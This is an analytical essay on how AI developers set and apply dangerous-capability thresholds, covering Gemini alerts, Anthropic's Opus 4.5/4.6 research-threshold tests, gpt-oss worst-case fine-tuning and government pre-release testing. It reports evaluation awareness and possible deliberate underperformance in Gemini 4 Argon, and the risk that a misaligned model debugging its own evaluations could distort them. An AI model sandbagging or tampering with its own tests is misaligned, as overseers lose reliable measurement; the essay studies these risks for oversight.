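Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released without a safety report (Fortune, 2025), was the first model to set off the company's cybersecurity alert. The threshold at the time was enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. Google concluded that the model had not reached this threshold, but added safeguards and began testing more often.

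Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, set off the same cybersecurity alert. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, reports that the model solved 17 of 28 medium challenges and 4 of 12 hard ones on a test of key attack skills. On a separate set of autonomous hacking exercises, it solved all 13 medium ones and 3 of the 13 hard ones. Google again concluded that the model was below the threshold, which is plausible because it failed most of the hard challenges.

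Deep Think also reached the early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because Google found that it had enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios and at certain stages. A model reaches the threshold itself if it can help significantly with scientific protocols, making someone with few resources substantially more able to cause mass casualties. Google did not decide whether Deep Think had reached that threshold. Its results table lists the outcome as "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached; proactive mitigations in place."

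The evidence was mixed. Deep Think scored higher than any earlier Gemini model on every multiple-choice test, but passing such tests proves little. Experts graded its answers to open questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models, and a few were precise enough that someone might have been able to act on them. However, Google's experts also found gaps in what the model could tell an attacker. Google ran all these tests without the new safeguards, so the results, unlike those of OpenAI's quizzes on abrin and anthrax, reflect the model's own ability.

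Google described its response as "a precautionary approach". It trained and filtered the model to stop it from giving dangerous answers, monitored for serious misuse, restricted abusive accounts, and tested whether jailbreaks could defeat these measures. It also wrote an internal safety case. Its security for the model's weights already met the level the framework recommended for a model at the threshold.

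This was close to what the 2025 framework required for a model that had reached the threshold: safeguards, a safety case that the company's governance bodies accepted, and the same level of security. So Google treated Deep Think much as it would have treated a model it knew to be dangerous, although an alert allows a lighter response.

Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests, and it scored 9.9 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on following instructions while remaining safe. Google did not attribute this to the weapons safeguards in particular.

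### What happened to the open question

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) states that the company initially could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the weapons threshold, but that later analysis "confirmed that the CCL was not met". Anthropic has never published a comparable conclusion about Opus 4. Google deserves credit for finishing the work, but it announced the result in one sentence and did not describe the analysis.

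Google also changed the threshold in September 2025, replacing the wording about mass casualties with the current wording about expected harm, which also covers people with medium resources. It called the new framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Under this framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the weapons alert.

Gemini 3 Pro was not obviously less capable than Deep Think in biology. It scored significantly higher on questions about laboratory work and about the same on virology troubleshooting. Google had other reasons to think it was safe. Experts who tried to extract dangerous help from it found that it mostly saved time in gathering public information. Google also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories in which novices used models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, an outsider can't tell how much of the change came from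 better evidence and how much from the new definition. Here too, the developer kept the model's weapons safeguards in place despite the change.

The cybersecurity alert remained in effect for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges on the key-skills test, up from Deep Think's 4 about three months earlier. An increase that large in one model generation would use up most safety margins. Google had already added a harder set of 13 challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of those from start to finish, so Google concluded that it was below the threshold.

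Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* in February 2026. According to a summary by the archive ConductAtlas, also titled *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model set off the cybersecurity alert without reaching the threshold. It was the fourth model to do so. Google can't use an alert that has been on for most of a year to decide when to start preparing, so it has to rely on the harder tests.

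### "Cannot rule out"

The Gemini 3 Pro report also contains Google's clearest rule for doubtful cases. If the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. The company builds a safety margin into this judgement to allow for the limits of its tests and its understanding of the threats.

The buffer between the alert and the threshold (12 points in the invented example) mainly allows for progress before the next round of tests, while this margin (5 points) allows for errors in the current round. A company that tested its models every day would need almost no buffer, but it would still need the same margin.

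Google uses a rule-out rule, but the 2026 framework does not state it as clearly. The framework's criteria for accepting risk cover a model whose assessment "indicates" that it has reached a threshold, and one whose assessment indicates that it has not. They do not mention a model whose assessment is inconclusive. Google could probably change how it handles doubtful cases without changing the framework.

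Google's 2026 framework added "Tracked Capability Levels" for dangers that are significant but fall short of the severe harm behind its main thresholds. A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness if it is good enough at evading basic oversight that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Because this definition includes doubt, Google doesn't need to prove that such a model is dangerous. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the tracked levels an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

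Google applied these rules to a much stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says that without safeguards it cannot rule out the model "approaching" three levels: the main thresholds for cybersecurity and for biological information, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. It says it has added safeguards in response.

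"Approaching" is an odd word here, because Google's label for doubtful models is about being *at* a threshold, and Google already has the alert for models that are approaching one. On a literal reading, Google has said only that Argon might be close to the thresholds. Google may mean that Argon could have reached them, and thezvi interprets the finding as "potentially crossing" them. The difference matters for knowing whether the rule-out rule applied or Google was using its discretion.

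Argon's test results may also be less reliable than those of earlier models. thezvi reports that Argon recognizes much more often that it is being evaluated, and finds mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. The weapons-risk assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance. A safety margin is supposed to cover this type of error, but it is hard to say how many points to allow for a model that may be deliberately underperforming.

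Google first released Argon to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders and planned to widen access later, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Google said these defenders and its own teams would get the model "without cyber guardrails", in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. The main protection against misuse by these users is Google's choice of whom to trust. This avoids refusing legitimate users, but it can't prevent misuse by someone who passes the vetting.

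### How other frameworks treat an unclear result

Most other developers have written less about uncertainty than Google has. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the key wording on capability thresholds as of December 2025, and none of the passages from the five companies below states a safety margin for uncertain tests.

| Developer | Operative words | Burden of proof | Anything like a margin? | While the result is unclear |
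|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "When evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold | Safeguards need proof of the capability | None stated | Nothing triggers the safeguards |
| Meta | "assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold" | Stopping development needs a finding of danger | Two lower risk levels | No stated rule |
| Microsoft | "a robust indication of whether a model possesses a tracked capability" | Not assigned | Lower risk levels | No stated rule |
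| xAI | thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" | Not assigned | Depends on where xAI sets its numbers | xAI decides |
| NVIDIA | No capability thresholds, by METR's count | Not assigned | None stated | No threshold to apply |

Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which makes precaution harder to argue for. Anyone claiming that a model has reached a threshold must show both that it can help bring about the scenario and that nothing else could help as much. Doubt about either point favours the less restrictive treatment.

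Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk. For weapons, "medium" means some help for an expert trying to make a known weapon, and "high" includes meaningful help for someone with a general scientific education. These levels can work as early warnings if the lower ones trigger some safeguards, though test results can be unclear at any level.

xAI relies more heavily than most developers on numerical benchmarks. This makes its decisions easier to check, as long as it commits to acting on the numbers. By April 2026 it had a policy under a new name, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes tests under that framework for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

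Good testing matters a great deal where safeguards depend on proof. METR found that seven of the twelve published frameworks, including Amazon's, Meta's and Microsoft's, contain plans to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing. xAI's and NVIDIA's do not.

### The EU code and American state laws

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly calls for a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes in part, developers that sign the code must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must therefore always define the next danger level in advance, as Anthropic once promised to do for ASL-4.

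The same measure requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for three sources of uncertainty:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because of weak elicitation.
- The safeguards may fail, or users may find a way around them.

A signatory should go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with the margin included. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as a rule-out rule does. However, the code requires only an "appropriate" margin, which the developer proposes. In the invented example, a signatory could not treat a model that scored 69 as safely below 70, but the code doesn't specify whether 65 or 53 would be low enough.

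Google DeepMind's framework now lists some of the same uncertainties, such as later improvements in capability and safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". But these are factors that the company's assessment of the remaining risk "could take into account", which is weaker than the code's requirement.

The code is voluntary, while the duties in the EU's AI Act are binding. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers can demonstrate compliance with the Act by signing the code, which requires them to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that ignores the safety margin in late 2026 therefore risks losing its simplest way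 of showing that it complies with the Act, although ignoring the margin is not in itself an offence.

Under California's Senate Bill 53, developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation for departing from their own published frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act creates a similar duty to publish and follow a framework, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

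These state laws make the wording of a framework more important, and they may encourage developers to promise less. A promise to consider a response "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to apply safeguards whenever the company cannot rule out a capability. The EU code is better in this respect because it sets a minimum that applies whatever the developer writes.

### How independent graders score the frameworks

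Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

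Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

Setting and operating thresholds falls under "risk analysis and evaluation", where the median score was 17 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would still have scored only 39 percent there, the lowest such figure among the four areas graded. Companies could therefore improve their thresholds and margins much less by copying each other than they could improve their governance. Every company also scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a defined tolerance, a company has no principled way to choose the size of a margin, because it hasn't said what the margin is supposed to protect.

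Stelling and colleagues also criticise frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, since this could let standards fall across the industry. Google's current framework does this by allowing the company to count a model's added risk as low if rivals offer similarly capable models with few safeguards. OpenAI's clause about rivals at least requires the company to acknowledge publicly that it has lowered its requirements.

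The grades are for written commitments from 2025, so they don't cover Google's tracked levels or Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. They also don't measure conduct, so they don't reflect OpenAI's caution with ChatGPT agent or the gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

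## Releasing a model first and testing it afterwards

The frameworks and the EU code assume that a developer has test results when it decides whether to release a model. It could instead release the model under ordinary safeguards and finish the dangerous-capability tests while people are using it. OpenAI did this with one important test in September 2024, when it released o1-preview before completing a hands-on laboratory study. Companies rarely defend this approach by name, but there is a reasonable case for it.

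### The case for releasing first

Users quickly find things that a company's own tests miss. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after the new version had done well in testing. Users noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began removing the update three days after launch. OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models gradually to learn from real use, although it presents this as an addition to testing before release.

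Tests before release also go out of date as people find better ways to use a model. Acting too early is risky too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act before the evidence is available. A company makes a similar mistake if it builds expensive safeguards against the wrong danger.

A developer can also limit the damage from a mistake by starting with few users. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would first give its Mythos model to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks before wider release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). If a later test goes badly, a company that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off, as in the one-month example.

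Releasing a model first and testing it afterwards works well for harms that are common and visible. Millions of people could see that GPT-4o had started flattering its users. Few people would use a model to plan a biological attack, and those who did would try to hide it, so ordinary use reveals very little about that danger. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its model is above the threshold, and that a model above the threshold has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each quarter, as in the worked example. After a full year without a catastrophe, the developer should still think there is a 29.9 percent chance that the model is above the threshold.

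Stelling and colleagues point out that traditional high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. A developer can't rely on this if the first accident might be irreversible.

The other advantages are smaller than they look. A lab can switch off a model, but users keep any instructions they have already copied. Limited access helps only while the limits hold, and they failed for Mythos Preview, which a few contractors could access for about two weeks through a flaw in their platform. People get better at using a model after release, which is a good reason to repeat the tests but not to delay the first round.

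### Late tests and late reports

Complaints that a company released a model "without safety testing" can refer to any of three practices:

- **Testing after release.** The developer doesn't know whether the model is dangerous when people start using it.
- **Reporting after release.** The developer has tested the model and knows the results, but the public doesn't.
- **Continued testing under the higher standard.** The developer has unclear results, applies the stronger safeguards, and goes on investigating. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and Google did it with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

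Testing a model only after release leaves a possibly dangerous model without safeguards because nobody has checked whether it needs them. If a company tests before release but reports the results late, outsiders can't check its decision while it could still be changed. But on launch day, outsiders can't tell whether a company has tested without publishing the results or hasn't tested at all.

Four releases in 2025 drew complaints of this type.

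| Model | Released | Safety report | Company's reply | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | It had tested the model before launch | Late report, on OpenAI's account |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Six pages in mid-April, a 17-page document on 28 April | The release was "experimental", and the charge of broken promises was "inaccurate" | Late report on Google's own tests, and government testing after release |
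| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate report | It was not a frontier model | No report to be late |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | An adviser said that xAI had run dangerous-capability tests | Late report, on xAI's account |

#### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet. Critics said that releasing it without a report broke Google's July 2023 promise at the White House to publish reports on all major public releases that advanced the state of the art. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google considered the release "experimental" and planned to publish a model card later. Model cards are short documents on a model's abilities and risks, and Google had been one of the first to propose them, in 2019.

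Google published the six-page card about three weeks after launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency", Fortune reported. He had also complained that companies were falling behind on reports they had volunteered to produce, first to the Biden administration and then under a G7 code of conduct.

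The dispute returned in August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The letter also objected that Google had mentioned outside testers without naming them or disclosing whether the UK AI Security Institute was among them. Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and with outside experts, including Apollo Research and the security company Dreadnode. But even if Google had finished its own tests before the March release, the government's institute could test the model only afterwards, because Google had not shared it earlier.

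Calling a release experimental is a weak excuse when anyone can use the model, because the label does nothing to limit misuse. The April document described "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and this was the first model to set off Google's cybersecurity alert. The public learned of those results 34 days after it got the model. If the tests had found dangerous capabilities, the public would already have had access to them for a month when the report came out.

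Some people in AI safety thought the letter focused on the wrong date, because they expect most of the risk to come from a company's use of its own models before release. That is a fair point about priorities, but it strengthens the case against late testing, since internal use starts even earlier than release.

#### Deep research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to its highest-paying subscribers first. It published its report on the tool's risks 23 days later, when it widened access. Critics objected that customers already had a powerful research tool whose risks OpenAI had not described. OpenAI said that it had run its safety tests and internal reviews before the first launch. If so, the limited launch capped exposure, but only OpenAI could use the test results to decide whether the launch should go ahead.

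OpenAI argued that it owed no separate report for GPT-4.1 because the model did not advance the frontier. This can be a good argument, because a model weaker than ones already tested needs less testing. But the claim that the model is weaker also needs evidence, which critics wanted to see.

xAI's case is the hardest to defend of the four. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for launching Grok 4, which it promoted as the world's best model, with no safety documentation. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. xAI published no results for six weeks, so for that time outsiders had only his word.

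In these replies, the companies said that they had already tested the model or that it didn't need a report. None of them defended testing after release. They could make their claims much easier to check by including in the eventual report the date of each test and the version of the model tested. A reader could then see which results the company had when it decided to release the model.

### A laboratory trial with novices

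Testing a model after release works only if the results come before any harm. Many cybersecurity tests take hours or days. In biology, the quick tests no longer provide much evidence about whether a model is dangerous, and the better tests are slow.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far of whether AI helps novices. The trial closely resembles the study that Karnofsky's primer placed one step below the impossible ideal. Luca Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

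The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, they had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, in which they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

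#### What the trial found

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use routinely. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the 55.3 percent of the internet group who did. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of these were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group. When they pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely,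 to 2.62.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice had little chance of noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. These findings support one argument for release-first testing, that written tests can poorly predict what happens when ordinary people use a model. But Hong and colleagues found this in a controlled trial that did not require releasing a model.

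#### How much doubt it leaves

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The team had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73 percent chance of detecting one that tripled them.

Suppose a developer starts with a 30 percent probability that its model is dangerous, where "dangerous" means doubling a novice's odds, and that the trial would wrongly flag a harmless model 5 percent of the time. Learning only that the trial found no significant effect would lower the probability to about 22 percent. If "dangerous" means tripling the odds, it would fall to about 11 percent. Neither is low enough to drop safeguards that are ready to use, because the break-even in the worked example is 10 percent. The full data are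 more reassuring, because the AI group finished slightly less often than the internet group, but with nine successes in total, that comparison is weak evidence.

#### What it means for the precautions of 2025

Participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the first day of the trial, and GPT-5 from 7 August. Anthropic and OpenAI had put their stronger safeguards on these models without establishing that the models needed them. The trial may seem to suggest that the companies overreacted.

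The trial is evidence that these models gave a typical novice only modest help with laboratory work, and that scores on written tests had overstated their usefulness. Its results also suggest that very large effects are unlikely. Anyone who argued in 2025 that the models had already turned novices into competent virologists was probably wrong.

But it doesn't show that Opus 4 was below Anthropic's threshold. The participants did not have to obtain their own materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. In Anthropic's own trial, Opus 4 had looked most worrying in planning and acquisition. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, but a determined attacker could practise for much longer. 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of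 the worst case, and they expect both the models and people's skill in using them to improve. ChatGPT agent, the first model OpenAI treated as "High", is not among the models they list.

Even a clear negative result would not have made the precautions a mistake, because Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, when its tests were unclear and its safeguards were ready. The trial is more relevant to what a developer should do next, since it gives biologists whose questions the classifiers block some grounds for asking for a review.

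The trial would have come too late for a developer that released first and tested afterwards. Anthropic released Opus 4 five weeks before the trial began and three months before it ended. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, almost nine months after the release, when Anthropic already had newer and more capable models on the market. A company might get the results of its own study sooner. But a developer relying on this trial would have left the model under ordinary safeguards for at least three months and still been unsure at the end.

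### Published weights

A developer can't recall weights that it has published, so whatever testing it wants to rely on has to come first.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with open weights, less than three weeks after putting its strongest biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out before the release how dangerous malicious users could make the model. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a model that users can retrain.

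Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build such a model from scratch. Playing this attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained versions of it to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking. They kept those versions private.

Retraining easily cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero, and the model could stay as capable as before. In biology, the retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", on every internal test except one, where it led by one point. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and the model stayed below o3. None of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b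 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either area, even after this retraining.

This is an inability argument, and a better one than developers usually make, because OpenAI trained the model on the worrying tasks before concluding that it couldn't do them. Its weakness is that gpt-oss may not have been far below the biological threshold. OpenAI had justified its caution over ChatGPT agent by saying that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of that threshold, so a model slightly worse than o3 could also be close to it. On SecureBio's tests, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and SecureBio had also found ChatGPT agent about as good as o3 on most tasks. OpenAI may therefore have published a model that malicious users could make almost as capable in biology as ChatGPT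 agent, which it was protecting as a precaution.

Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have missed some of the model's potential, because their training data was limited and they gave the model only simple tools. The weights will also be available for years, while methods for improving models advance. If a repeat of the test next year gave a worse result, the developer of a hosted model could act on it, but the developer of gpt-oss could do little.

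OpenAI's decision also relied on a comparison with other open models. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss added little to what an attacker could get elsewhere. That is a good reason if the comparison is right, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to "High" without any single release looking like a significant step. They recommend considering the absolute risk as well.

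### Thirty days for the American government

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets the US government test some models before release if the developer agrees. A developer can give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model well before the public does, so the government could get access more than a month before general release, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before release.

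The scheme covers only models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Participation is voluntary, and the order bars its use as authority for compulsory licensing. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

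Thirty days is probably enough for most hacking tests, but not for a biological study like that of Hong and colleagues, whose laboratory work alone took eight weeks. The order also has no rule for unclear results. The developer may release a model even if the agencies can't tell whether it is dangerous, or are sure that it is. The scheme therefore moves some testing to before release, but doesn't require anyone to prove that the model is safe or dangerous.

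The administration finalised the details by early August but kept them secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". If a company stays silent, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has tested its model, as was the case with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

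Secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published and that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A check before release matters most for these developers because they can't fix a mistake afterwards.

The agencies also help to choose the trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, which quotes him, notes that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Anthropic had sued. A developer that fears such treatment has a reason to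 stay out of a voluntary scheme, even if the tests are useful.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a broader version in July 2026. His reviews would also take up to 30 days, and would start as voluntary but could become mandatory. Besides cybersecurity, they would cover biological threats and attempts by models to get around their safeguards, and they would apply to both open and closed models, Business Standard reported. If such a scheme had existed in March 2025, the British institute's counterpart in Washington would have received Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public did.

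The administration has since put more emphasis on companies checking themselves. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts the June scheme with the accord that six companies signed on 29 September. The accord relies on internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump called it "self-policing". In December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Neither deadline requires a company to finish testing a model before releasing it.

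## Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6: when tests can no longer rule a threshold out

Anthropic finished testing Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing them in November 2025 and February 2026, but could no longer learn much from the results. It had built a set of AI research tasks that a model below its next threshold should fail, and both models succeeded at most of them. Anthropic still concluded that neither had crossed the threshold, relying for Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

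### The AI R&D-4 threshold

A model reaches this threshold, called AI R&D-4 (for "research and development"), if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Models this capable might speed up AI progress until Anthropic's methods of assessing risk stopped working. A model that can do research without supervision could probably also do other complicated things unsupervised, so it matters more whether it is pursuing aims of its own.

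Anthropic considers this a very high bar. A junior researcher keeps a project going for weeks, works with colleagues and decides what to do when instructions are vague. A model that could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks would not meet the definition.

Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must apply ASL-3 security and write an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic already applied ASL-3 security to Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so the higher standard added only the affirmative case, which is demanding to write. The next threshold, AI R&D-5, covers models that dramatically accelerate AI progress, and would also require Anthropic to protect the weights against theft by states.

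### Passing the rule-out tests

Anthropic had two suites of research tests. In the first, the model had to improve machine-learning code, for example by making a small language model train faster. The second consisted of research tasks, some scaled down from projects Anthropic's staff had worked on. As with the easy biology tests, failing the second suite would rule the threshold out, but passing it would only mean that Anthropic had to look more closely.

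| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code (best result) | 100× | 252× | 190×, or 427× with an experimental setup |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× | 34× |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | Error of 5.3 | 5.71 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Second suite, overall score | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |

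Anthropic was somewhat reassured that Opus 4.5 had "just barely reached" its lines. That was true of the second suite, but in the first the model beat the line for training a language model by a factor of four.

Opus 4.6 still failed the hardest forecasting and compiler tasks, and did slightly worse than Opus 4.5 on both. Anthropic decided that the first suite was too close to saturation to be useful and planned to stop using it, though it could have cited these failures as evidence that the model was below the threshold.

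The result on low-level code was the most worrying. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic concluded that the scaffold might be limiting the model's performance more than the model's own abilities were. This weakens any argument that the model is incapable of a dangerous task, because such an argument depends on having seen the model's best performance, and changing the scaffold more than doubled the speedup.

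Anthropic also disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that ran these tests and analyse the results, because its staff were short of time. A misaligned model could use that access to distort the measurement of its own abilities. Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 and thought the risk was small, but it expects the problem to grow as staff accept code changes they don't fully understand.

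### Asking the staff

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked 18 technical employees to spend more than two hours trying the model on their own research. It recruited most of them from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. It then asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. All 18 said no, although two called it a near-complete replacement, with significant caveats. Half of the 18 thought the model had at least doubled their productivity.

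Anthropic had decided before the survey that it would treat the threshold as ruled out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. Eight of the 18 could therefore have said the model had reached the threshold, and the survey would still have counted as ruling it out. That is a very weak standard for a rule-out test, though it made no difference here because the participants' answer was unanimous.

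Anthropic chose the 16 participants in the Opus 4.6 survey from a wider range of jobs because heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. It also changed the question, asking whether, with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, the model could probably become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

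Anthropic contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with these, such as doubts that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. According to Anthropic, each of the five had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported the final result as none out of 16.

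The participants' comments are more informative than the count. Several thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, and it sometimes finished a week of junior-level work in less than a day with some help. But it lacked taste, lost track of large bodies of code and struggled to change its plans when it learned something new. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had failed many real research tasks that a junior researcher would have considered straightforward. This is fairly good evidence that the model could not do the whole job in February 2026, but weaker evidence about what it could do with three months of better tools.

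Anthropic described the case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model". It said it was in a "gray zone" where it was unclear how close the model was to the threshold, and it expected that near-future models could well cross it. A few days after the release, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out "requires assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

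### Writing the report anyway

Anthropic had prepared for this in November, when it released Opus 4.5 and promised to write a "sabotage risk report" for every later frontier model clearly more capable. Each report would meet the standard for the affirmative case, so Anthropic could comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases". It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, while maintaining that the model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold.

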